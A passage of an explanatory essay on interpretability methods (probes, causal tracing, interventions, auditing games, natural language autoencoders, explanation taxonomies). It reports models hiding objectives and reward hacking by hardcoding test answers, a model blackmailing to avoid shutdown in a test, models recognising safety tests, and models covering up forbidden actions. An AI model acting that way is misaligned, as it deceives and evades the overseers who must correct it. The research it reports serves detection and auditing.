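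BERT could also see the word it was predicting in these runs. Elazar and colleagues repeated the runs with the word hidden, as it is in BERT's training. Deleting the broad part of speech then lowered accuracy from 57.0% to 33.3%, compared with 54.6% for random deletion. This is good evidence that BERT uses the broad part of speech. Deleting grammatical relations left accuracy at 4.7%, the same as random deletion, so there was no evidence that BERT uses them. Deleting phrase boundaries now lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

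Removing information about one feature can also remove information about another. Suppose that in a sample of toy pictures, the animals with collars are never in snow and the animals without collars always are. A probe for the collar could then rely equally on h3 and on the absence of h2. Deleting the probe's direction from a picture with snow, ears and no collar changes (h1, h2, h3) from (1, 1, 0) to (1, 0.5, 0.5), and the score drops from 3 to 2.5. A researcher would wrongly conclude that the network uses the collar, when the score fell because the deletion damaged the network's information about snow.

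The procedure can also remove too little, because it deletes only what a linear probe can find. Elazar and colleagues sometimes found that later layers had recovered the deleted property.

### Locating a fact and editing it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether the place where a network carries information it uses is also a good place to correct that information. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, reproduces correctly.

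The researchers located facts with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model assigned "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" reduced this to 0.001. The researchers then copied the original activations back into a few neighbouring layers at a time and inferred that the layers that restored most of the probability carried the fact. They edited facts with ROME, which changes the weights of one feed-forward block so that the model gives a chosen false answer, such as that a university in Madrid is in Sweden.

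Edits did not work best in the layers where tracing finds the fact, so tracing is not a guide to where to edit. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well an edit worked, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, the correlation between the tracing result and edit success was slightly negative.

ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tried except the last, so it may work too well for this to be a fair test. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. The choice of layer then explained much less on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

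Hase and colleagues conclude that researchers learn different things from tracing and editing. Tracing finds where information passes during a normal run, while an edit succeeds where a change can override that information. In the toy network, giving h3 a negative weight would lower the score of every animal with a collar, although h3 has no effect on any score now. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the network was already using the edited part. Hase and colleagues tested only short factual prompts on two fairly small models, and they don't claim that tracing is useless for understanding models.

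### Newer tests of truth probes and wrong answers

The same gap appears in larger models. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B, which had been instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They split the activations into sparse autoencoder features and ranked the features by how closely each lined up with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to each feature. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

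Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing the same number of features from the probe's list alone changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The first result is expected, because Tiwari and colleagues picked those features partly for their influence on the answer. The 6% is more informative, because those features were among the ones the probe weighted most heavily. The gap was smaller on statements held back from the ranking, at 12% against 8.5%.

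*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear method could read the hierarchical relations encoded in four models, but that the directions the method found had little control over the output of one of them, Qwen3 14B. A model can even encode the right answer while giving a wrong one. In one experiment in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the last layer recovered the right answer in 73.9% of the trials the model got wrong, about 37 times the chance rate.

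### How a stated harmful intent changes an answer

These results do not show what stops a model from using an answer it encodes. In November 2025, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced one such case in *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings*. They gave 129 two-option questions to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which answered all of them correctly. Its accuracy fell to 48.1% when a statement that the user meant to do harm came before each question. The statement made the choice close to random, since a model that reliably picked the wrong option would have scored near zero.

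Goel and colleagues compared three explanations:

- **The model no longer represents the right option as right.** They checked a feature that normally marks the correct answer. It was still more active on the right option than on the wrong one in all but 7% of cases.
- **The model selects the right option, and a later step reverses the choice.** Certain attention heads normally attend to the right option and carry its letter forward. After a harmful statement they often attended to the wrong one, so the problem arose before any late reversal.
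- **Refusal features interfere with those heads.** The evidence favoured this explanation.

In these heads, a query feature for needing an answer and a key feature for the correct answer normally raise attention to the right option. A query feature that Goel and colleagues call "refuse and redirect" counteracts this. It combines with features that detect harmful phrases to lower the attention score, so the two options end up with similar scores. It does not interact noticeably with the correct-answer feature.

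Suppressing the "refuse and redirect" feature brought accuracy back to 93%. Suppressing it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads had the same effect, which supports the proposed route much better than the overall recovery does. The account is still incomplete. If harm detection lowers attention to the right option, suppressing harm detection on that option should also raise accuracy, but it didn't do so consistently. Adding it to the wrong option did raise accuracy, to 81%. Anthropic presents the work as preliminary.

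### Predicting which features will steer

Researchers usually label a feature by the text that activates it, which shows what the feature encodes. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, looked for a better way to predict how a feature affects the model's output. When a model answers "What is the color of grass?", two of its active features appear to be about green. Suppressing one changes the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other leaves the answer unchanged.

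The difference comes from the later features each one connects to. The first connects to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green", and the second connects to features for writing colours as computer codes. When the question was instead about the code for green, suppressing the second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. The network therefore uses both features, but for different questions, and testing only one prompt would have made one of them look unused.

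To see whether this generalises, they assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, with one in each group that steered the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates and scored the position of the right one as

(rank − 1) / (number of candidates − 1)

A perfect ranking scores 0, and random guessing averages 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average score |
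|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| The same, plus the words it directly makes more likely | 0.446 |
| Activating texts, plus its later connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With activating texts alone, the ranking was barely better than guessing. The groups were deliberately hard, so this result doesn't mean that ordinary labels are nearly useless. Still, 0.355 is far from perfect, and there were only ten groups. The connections identified the right feature in a test where Claude Haiku 4.5 could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Of several features related to desperation, only one connected to features for acting on desperation, and only that one made the model blackmail someone when the researchers strengthened it.

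### Activations that no input produces

All these conclusions about use depend on interventions, which have problems of their own. Add a unit to the toy network:

- h4 = max(0, h1 − h2)
- y = 2·h1 + h2 + h4

h1 is never larger than h2, so no picture activates h4 and every score stays the same. Setting h2 to zero on the picture with snow and ears should lower the score by one point, but it also raises h4 to 1, so the score remains 3. This intervention creates a combination of activations that no picture produces, and the network's response to it hides h2's normal one-point contribution.

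Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that several common interventions push activations into combinations that normal inputs don't produce. This is often harmless because the difference doesn't affect later layers. It is dangerous when the difference activates a pathway that normal inputs leave inactive, because the output may then match the researcher's prediction for the wrong reason.

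It is hard to measure how often this happens because nobody knows the right mechanism in advance. To avoid this problem, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted silent pathways in four language models. Measuring how far an activation had moved from normal ones did not reliably identify the interventions that worked through a planted pathway. It worked much better to hold later units within their normal ranges and check whether the effect remained, unless the pathway used normal values in an abnormal combination.

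Interventions optimised by a search procedure were especially prone to the problem. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", 81–100% of the successful interventions found by distributed alignment search relied mainly on planted pathways when these were of the more visible kinds. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on units outside their normal range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% for a restricted form of the search on one grammar task. Simple replacements therefore deserve more trust than directions found by searching for the desired output.

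### Backups and counterweights

The unit h4 also behaves like the backup heads in GPT-2 small. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found the same behavior in whole attention layers, where removing one layer caused another to compensate. Because of this compensation, a removal test can make an important component look unimportant.

Removing one component at a time can also miss the backup, h4. Removing either h3 or h4 alone changes no score. Once h2 is gone, though, removing h4 lowers the score from 3 to 2, while removing h3 still has no effect. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a method that measures how much the effect of removing each component grows once the main ones are gone. On the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small, the method scored 0.94 at separating the eight known backup heads from other heads, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best method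 that used only the intact model scored 0.67.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that such components switch on at all. Suppose one component adds 3 to an answer's score and a later one always subtracts a third of whatever the first adds. Removing the first also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 2, not 3, and the second component seems to have compensated. To test this, they changed a component's signal in steps instead of deleting it. Of 81 later directions, 68 responded roughly in proportion, and 52 of those opposed the original signal. In the GPT-2 circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same pattern. If they are right, many supposed backups are already active in the intact model.

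### What defenders of probing answer

Ravichander and colleagues criticize probes but see a clear use for them when someone builds another system on a network's activations. In that case, the available information matters whether or not the original network needed it. They also think a probe's failure can be more informative than its success. Elazar and colleagues go further and treat a probe as a first step, on the grounds that a network cannot use information that isn't there.

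A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is missing. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied an image transformer trained to count up to ten objects. In its last layers, linear probes could read the total from the patches containing objects with over 90% accuracy, but patching those activations did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the probes did much worse, yet copying one object's activation from a picture of two objects into a picture of one could change the answer from 1 to 2.

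They argue that patching and probing complement each other. Patching shows that an activation affects the answer, but not what information it carries. When they copied a rectangle's activation from a picture of three objects into a picture of the rectangle alone, the network's answer rose to 2 but never to 3. The probes suggest that this is because the image patches in those layers carry only a rough estimate of the total.

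## Which kind of explanation reveals a model's faults

One can compare the kinds of explanation by how much they help someone about to release a model find its faults and predict what it will do next. How convincing an explanation looks is a poor guide to how much it helps. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that attribution, probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can all yield plausible accounts of networks with random weights.

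### Planting a flaw

Nobody has a full list of an ordinary model's faults, so it is hard to tell whether an explanation method has missed a fault or raised a false alarm. Researchers therefore deliberately train a fault into a model and check whether someone who doesn't know about it can find it using the method.

Ribeiro and colleagues showed 27 graduate students ten predictions from their wolf classifier, first without explanations and then with LIME's. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The same students answered both times, so a second look at the pictures may account for some of the change.

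Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, who introduced concept activation vectors in 2018, ran the caption experiment that Gilpin and colleagues recommend as a model. They used captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and tested whether each network relied on the caption or the picture by removing the captions. A network that relied on captions would then do badly. The TCAV scores for "caption" and for the object closely followed the results of this test. Kim and colleagues also showed 50 people salience maps of the networks and asked whether the caption or the picture mattered more. Their answers were right 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

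Concept vectors seem clearly more useful than salience maps here, but the comparison isn't quite even, because Kim and colleagues already suspected the captions and so knew which vector to train. Someone who had never thought of captions would not have known to test for them.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied that harder case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They trained networks on X-rays and on photographs of dogs, with an added cue that gave away the answer, such as a small tag, a stripe or a blurred background. They then tested attribution maps, concept vectors and rankings of the most influential training examples, assuming the user did not know the cue. None reliably revealed the cue, and the blur was especially hard to detect. Attribution maps sometimes also pointed to a cue in networks that didn't rely on it. A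 blurred background is harder to identify from a map than snow is, because blur has no particular location, and a person who sees the background highlighted might conclude that the network relies on the grass.

### Predicting the model's answers

An explanation that conveys how a model works should help people predict its outputs, and this can be tested without planting a flaw. In 2020, Hase and Bansal had people study a classifier's answers, with or without explanations, and then guess its answers on new inputs. Hase and Bansal withheld the explanations while people guessed, because an explanation can give the answer away. In a second version, people saw one input with the classifier's answer and an explanation, then predicted whether a small change to the input would change the answer.

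Of the five methods the study tested, LIME helped people predict a model's answers on tabular data, and a prototype-based method helped them predict its answers to the changed inputs. The study found no clear benefit in the other cases. People's ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones would help them, which is a good reason not to choose a method by how much users like it.

Colin, Fel and colleagues ran a much larger study in 2022, with 1,150 participants and several attribution methods. The maps helped people predict the outputs of a classifier that told huskies from wolves by their backgrounds, and of one that identified plants from their leaves. They did not help with ordinary ImageNet photographs chosen because the network often misclassified them. A map shows which part of an image the network relied on, which is enough to reveal the fault when that part is the wrong one,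 but much less useful when the network relies on the right animal and still misclassifies it.

### Auditing games

A language model's flaw can be a goal that the model can conceal. Asking the model about its goals is then not enough, and its written reasoning can leave out what determined its answer. In an auditing game, one group trains a model with a hidden flaw and another group has to find it.

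Marks and colleagues ran the best-known auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model on invented documents that described 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. Four teams then tried to find this hidden objective. The three with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only chat with the model, did not.

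That result doesn't show how much internal methods contributed apart from access to the training data, though it is often cited in their favour. The successful teams could search the training documents, where the biases were written down. Sparse autoencoders helped, but later work suggests that this was partly because they led auditors to those documents.

The experiment was also small, with one model and four teams, and no team can take part twice. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the teams with an AI agent and the single model with 56. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. Each was then trained in one of two ways not to admit to it.

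The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigates a model and submits ten guesses, and it succeeds if any of them is right. It played each model 16 times with each set of tools. These are some of the overall results:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Uses the model's internals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with many generated prompts | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with many generated prompts | No | 53.2% |
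| Forcing the first words of the answer, with many generated prompts | No | 51.6% |
| Reading summaries from Petri, an automatic auditor | No | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The top three tools work by taking the model out of its usual role. For example, one model gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. When it had to write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent investigated this lead. None of the internal tools helped with that behaviour.

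Internal tools helped with some models. On those trained from documents, with the milder training against confessing, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with ordinary chat. One of the most useful was the *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, such as "What language is this text in?" On a model with a bias against AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with an activation oracle and 15 with each of two outside tools.

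Sheshadri and colleagues also found that an accurate tool may not help the agent that uses it. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing the expected test answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder found directly relevant features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Steering models towards honesty made the audits worse, because the steered models often confessed to faults they did not have. A better auditor might use the same evidence more effectively, so the ranking partly reflects Haiku 4.5's abilities.

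The planted behaviours also favour outside tools because success means naming what the model does, and most behaviours show up in its outputs once someone finds the right prompt. In the game of Marks and colleagues, the task is instead to explain why a model has dozens of odd habits. No single answer from the model shows the reason, so internal methods have more to add.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

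In May 2026, Anthropic tried a new internal method on that game. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two networks to pass an activation back and forth through a piece of English text. Both start as copies of the model under study:

- The *verbaliser* turns an activation into text. It reads a fixed prompt asking for a description, in which the activation takes the place of one word's embedding, and writes four or five short passages.
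- The *reconstructor* turns the text back into an activation. It keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the text, and a learned linear step converts its own last activation into a guess at the original.

If h is the original activation, V the verbaliser and R the reconstructor, training minimises

L = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser can't, because there is no gradient through a choice of words, so it learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward the smaller the reconstructor's error. The result is usually given as the fraction of variance explained:

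FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect.

The loss does not require readable text, and in early runs the text sometimes degenerated into garble while the score went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both networks on summaries of the text leading up to each activation. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote these summaries, with instructions to imagine what a language model would be thinking at that point. This first step alone gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. The main training then raises the score to between 0.6 and 0.8, with a penalty that keeps the verbaliser close to the style of the summaries. Paraphrasing the descriptions, or translating them into French, lowers the score only a little, so the two networks are probably not using a private code.

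A description can score well on reconstruction by covering what accounts for most of the variance in the activation, whether or not the network uses it. In the toy wolf network, the three units have a total variance of 0.6875 across the eight pictures. Suppose a verbaliser always reports the snow and the ears but never the collar. The reconstructor gets h1 and h2 right but has to guess 0.5 for h3, for a loss of 0.25 and an FVE of 0.64. If the verbaliser reports the snow and the collar instead, the reconstructor has to guess only h1, and only in snowy pictures, for a loss of 0.125 and an FVE of 0.82. The second description scores better, although it leaves out the ears, which can add 2 points to the wolf score, and includes the collar, which adds nothing.

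### What the audits found

The auditor in the new game was an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the target was the version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with the reward-model biases. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the auditor found the underlying motive in 12–15% of runs when it had the new tool and no access to training data. Without the tool, it succeeded in less than 3% of runs, even when it had other interpretability tools.

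This is a real gain, and the verbaliser's own training did not include the invented documents, although it started as a copy of the target and so had some knowledge of them in its weights. The auditor still failed at least 85% of the time. The tool did not significantly increase the number of odd habits the auditor found, and mainly helped it connect a habit to the idea of reward-model bias. When the auditor could search the collection that contained the invented documents, searching worked well and the tool added nothing.

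The choice of layer mattered too. The successful version read a layer just before the middle of the model. Versions trained on a layer two thirds of the way through often named particular biases but never the general idea behind them.

The most persuasive result involves a fault that nobody introduced on purpose. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions repeatedly referred to the user as a Russian speaker well before any Russian appeared, and in one prompt they did so even before the word "vodka". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and later found such examples in the data.

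Other groups have since tested the method on smaller secrets. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used models trained to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from the trained model's and put the differences into words, which recovered the secret for most of the models. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used a model that had to look up a fact with a broken tool and sometimes invented an answer without disclosing it. The test checks whether descriptions of the model's activations contain phrases such as "mock license records", which would suggest that the model represents the answer as fake. The results varied so much between training runs that the paper doesn't use them to compare versions of the method.

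### False details and edited descriptions

The descriptions contain many false statements. For a text on Korean history, one description named a royal chronicle that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were right more often than names and quotations, and that claims repeated at neighbouring words were more reliable. They advise reading the descriptions for themes and checking anything important with another method.

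In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that invented claims became more common during training in three families of open models. They propose a reconstructor that predicts the whole range of activations that fit a text instead of a single best guess. This limited the increase while keeping the gains in usefulness.

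One can check a description by editing it. Opus 4.6 had to continue a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the line break, the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching changes elsewhere, ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. The new line ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Some of the other completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

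The edit might just have made the word "mouse" more likely, a problem that a second experiment avoids. Opus was asked for a random odd number, but its instructions revealed that even numbers earned a reward, and it nearly always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steering with the difference made odd numbers much more common, although the edit contained no numbers. The setup is fragile, however, and the original behaviour did not seem to occur through Anthropic's public interface.

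### What kind of explanation the text is

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their method describes what an activation encodes at one point but gives no insight into the algorithms a model carries out. Classified by what it explains, the text it produces is therefore a representation explanation. It is also local, because it covers one activation on one input.

A natural language autoencoder's description of an activation can read as a claim about processing, such as "the model plans to end the line with 'rabbit'". Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that training never checks claims of this kind. Suppose a description says that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first half may be enough for the reconstructor. Replacing the second half with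 a false purpose, such as guessing the reader's social class, would change the reconstruction score only as far as the new words changed the reconstructed activation. A false purpose worded in similar terms could score just as well.

Some evidence suggests that truth affects the score. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from the descriptions, removing true ones hurt reconstruction more than removing false ones. Šekrst and Geld reply that removing false claims close to the topic also hurt it more than removing unrelated ones, as one would expect if the score measured closeness to the topic rather than truth. The deleted claims were also all about the input text, not about what the model was doing with it.

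The objection matters most when the descriptions are used to find out whether a model suspects it is being tested, which is the use Anthropic cares about most. Descriptions suggested this suspicion on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The rate generally fell when researchers made test prompts more realistic, and rose when they steered the model towards the idea of being tested. So the descriptions track something that differs between tests and real use. But Šekrst and Geld point out that an activation that records only that a prompt looks artificial would behave the same way, and that nobody can check a model's belief independently.

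The text isn't self-explanation, even though a copy of the model writes it, because that copy is a separate network that reads the activation afterwards, and the model's answer doesn't depend on the description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues hope that this makes the verbaliser candid even when the model is not, because the verbaliser's reward depends on conveying the activation. Activation oracles raise the same classification problem, with the added risk that the question put to them can suggest an answer. In one test, rewording the questions shifted their scores by up to 10%.

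*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim by whether it is true of the activation, and explicitly leaves out whether the text describes what the model computes next. Separating the two questions seems right, since answering the second requires an intervention.

### Why two teams gave up on complete reverse engineering

For years, the most ambitious aim of research on circuits was to recover a network's whole algorithm. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it had dropped this goal. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they were disappointed by both their own progress and other people's. Sparse autoencoders still left large errors that showed no sign of going away. Components that compensate for each other made the results of interventions hard to interpret. Models had also begun to act over many steps,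 with tools and long written reasoning, which most existing methods could not handle.

Nanda and colleagues' experience with sparse autoencoders shaped the decision. They spent much of 2024 improving the autoencoders and judged the results by how well they reconstructed activations with few features, but it was never clear how useful a better score was. They learned more from testing the autoencoders on practical tasks. They had expected a classifier built on a few interpretable features to handle unfamiliar inputs better than an ordinary probe, but it mostly did not. The autoencoders also did poorly at removing knowledge from a model. The team still rates them highly for discovering things nobody was looking for, but thinks that someone who knows what to look for should collect examples of it and use a simpler method.

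In a case from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misbehaviour on a set of safety tests, because it often recognised them as tests. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction for this recognition. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this direction. The researchers did not need to understand most of what the model was doing to find a fault that the tests had missed.

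Anthropic's own team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team's main aim had been to understand networks fully by splitting them into parts and describing how the parts interact. The team now favours work that can help with safety within 18 months, because explaining a network completely had proved difficult and the need for partial explanations had grown. Claude models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the company needed to find out why. Newer models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their outputs reveals less. Tools that turn activations into text are now the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on its deployed models, although Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

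### Those who still pursue it

Neither team says that complete reverse engineering is impossible. Nanda and colleagues call it one bet among several and want people to judge it by results on practical tasks. Some readers objected to that standard in the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. One wrote that the most important discoveries rarely come with a plan for their use, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their discoveries would change. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from small improvements. The first argument is hard to test, because it could be used to defend any line of research that has not yet produced anything.

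Cammarata thinks the field turned to sparse autoencoders because it wrongly believed that units were too tangled to read. If most units are readable as they stand, researchers can study the network directly, with AI agents running the experiments at scale. He reports similar results in models with trillions of parameters, and says his retrained image classifier is the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands.

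If he is right, one of DeepMind's reasons, the errors that sparse autoencoders introduce, no longer applies. But components would still compensate for each other, and an agent's behaviour would still unfold over hundreds of steps. Legible units also don't guarantee that faults will be found. In AuditBench, the agent had the relevant features and did not use them.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give a better argument for keeping mechanistic methods, and it counts against their own tool. A model with a hidden trigger might be unable to put that trigger into words, even though a probe could detect it. A verbaliser is also a full language model, so it can infer things that are not in the activation. Probes and sparse autoencoders are much simpler and have less capacity to do this. Goodfire could test its approach in the same way as the others, since the AuditBench models are public and an auditing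 agent could work from descriptions of their units.

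## Whether the classification holds up

The text from a natural language autoencoder is hard to classify, and so are many older methods, partly because of the 2018 classification itself.

### Where the classes overlap

Gilpin and colleagues' class of self-explaining models overlaps with their other two classes because it is defined by how an explanation is produced rather than by what it explains.

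Suppose a unit in an image network responds only to birds' heads. Gilpin and colleagues classify this finding as a representation explanation if researchers discover it after training, through network dissection. If the network was trained so that its units would pick out coherent parts of a picture, they count the network as self-explaining, although the fact about the unit is the same. They also mention decision trees built from such units under self-explaining models, but put other decision trees under processing. Because they recommend different tests for each class, the same claim about a unit would be tested differently depending on how the network was trained.

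Another problem is that the processing class combines two kinds of explanation. Gilpin and colleagues compare its explanations to an execution trace, but admit that some of them do not represent the underlying decision process. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, call an explanation *introspective* if it comes from the process that made the decision, and a *post-hoc rationalisation* if it comes from a separate system or from watching the decisions from outside. They point out that infinitely many explanations fit any finite set of decisions, and that a user may be unable to tell which kind they have received.

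An execution trace is introspective, while LIME's linear model is a rationalisation. Both can belong to the "processing" class if it is defined only by the question its methods address, why this input led to this output, and not by how well they answer it. The class should then no longer be compared to an execution trace, because the comparison implies better evidence than most of its methods can offer.

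Some methods, such as TCAV and circuits, also fit two classes because they deal with both a representation and an output. Rule extraction from single neurons is a less obvious case. The KT method, which Gilpin and colleagues put under processing, goes through a network layer by layer and finds an if-then rule for when each neuron is active. A later step merges these into rules that use only the inputs.

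In the toy wolf network, the rule for h1 would be "active if there is snow and the ears are pointed", which is the correct label that network dissection missed. After merging, it becomes "if there is snow and the ears are pointed, the score is 3". The rule about h1 explains a representation and the merged rule explains an output, so the method's class depends on where the procedure stops. This is a problem only if each method must belong to a single class.

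### Ten taxonomies and six shared methods

Søgaard, in *Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks* (2022), examined ten other taxonomies and found each redundant, incomplete or inconsistent. Several have the same flaw as Gilpin and colleagues' taxonomy. Kotonya and Toni, for example, have a class for explanations based on attention, which is part of the model, alongside classes for rules and summaries, which are forms an explanation can take. Rules derived from attention weights therefore fit two classes.

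Even "post hoc", a term most of the ten rely on, can mean after the network has answered, when it describes an explanation of one output, or after training, when it describes a probe. Søgaard asks what to call a probe trained together with the network during its last round of training.

Six methods appeared in more than one of the surveys, and the surveys classified four of them differently. The differences concerned whether a method was local or global, or intrinsic or post hoc, the two most widely shared distinctions in the field. For instance, most of the surveys classify LIME as local, but one classifies it as both local and global. Six methods is a small sample, but if surveys classify even LIME inconsistently, they are unlikely to be more consistent about obscure methods.

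Søgaard's replacement has two axes:

- **Local or global.** A method is global if it fits parameters to data, as training a probe does. Otherwise it is local.
- **Forward or backward.** A method is backward if it sends gradients or similar scores back through the network. Otherwise it is forward.

Strict definitions make it possible to derive results about whole classes of methods. Søgaard concludes, for example, that only global methods can be unfaithful, because a local method reads off a quantity without approximating anything. But this follows from defining faithfulness as the absence of fitting error. Guided backpropagation would then count as faithful, although Adebayo and colleagues got nearly the same map from a network with random weights as from a trained one. Søgaard allows that people can misinterpret such a quantity, but this doesn't help someone decide whether to rely on the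 map.

The new scheme also has trouble with familiar methods. Søgaard classifies LIME as local, but LIME fits a linear model to altered copies of the input, which should make it global under his definition. The definition makes no exception for copies of a single input, though he could reply that they need not represent a wider population. He also lists concept activation methods as forward, although the TCAV score uses a gradient.

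A more serious objection is that neither axis records what an explanation is about. A probe and a proxy model trained on the network's answers are both global and forward, but the probe describes what a layer contains, while the proxy imitates the network's output. Despite its faults, Gilpin and colleagues' scheme puts them in different categories.

### Why careful taxonomies disagree

*A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (Speith, 2022) covers eleven papers and identifies four approaches to classification. Some taxonomies sort methods by how they work, some by what they produce, some by several conceptual dimensions, such as whether an explanation is local or global, and some by a mix of these criteria. Two taxonomies can therefore put the same method in different places without either being wrong. For example, three papers correctly list LIME under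 different labels: surrogate models, simplification (which here means the same thing) and feature importance.

Researchers who use similar categories still classify some methods differently. McDermid and colleagues classify integrated gradients as based on gradients, and DeepLIFT, another attribution method, as based on perturbing the input. Samek and Müller put integrated gradients under perturbation and DeepLIFT under methods that exploit the network's structure. Either label for integrated gradients is defensible, because the method calculates gradients at a series of altered inputs. TCAV is a "concept model" in one paper and a "meta-explanation" (an explanation built from other explanations) in another.

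Speith proposes treating the criteria as separate dimensions and letting a method have several values on many of them. LIME's result could then be classified as both a surrogate model and a measure of feature relevance. This seems the right remedy, provided the dimensions stay few. Sokol and Flach list more than 30, and Speith objects that such a long list no longer gives an overview.

Speith's dimensions do not include what an explanation is about. Counterfactual explanations state what change to an input would have changed the output. They and TCAV both count as feature relevance. Speith notes that the features are quite different, since TCAV uses concepts a person has defined and counterfactuals use the input's own variables, and suggests adding subcategories.

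The confusion continues in two papers from 2025. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* cites Speith on misleading names and also proposes another taxonomy. *DeformAr* describes Ferrando and colleagues' scheme as sorting methods by component, although that scheme's main division is between locating behaviour and decoding information.

### Sorting by the question someone asks

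According to *Developing and Refining a Multidimensional Taxonomy of Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2026), some taxonomies classify methods, others classify explanations, and a smaller group starts from what users need to have explained. Zednik, in *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), also starts from the user. He adapts David Marr's levels of analysis into four questions, which one could ask about a network that assesses loan applications:

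- **What** does it do? The answer gives the risk score for each combination of inputs.
- **Why** does it do that? The answer relates the scores to the world, for example to a tendency of people with low incomes to miss repayments.
- **How** does it do it? The answer describes the intermediate states between input and output.
- **Where** does it do it? The answer identifies the hardware that holds those states.

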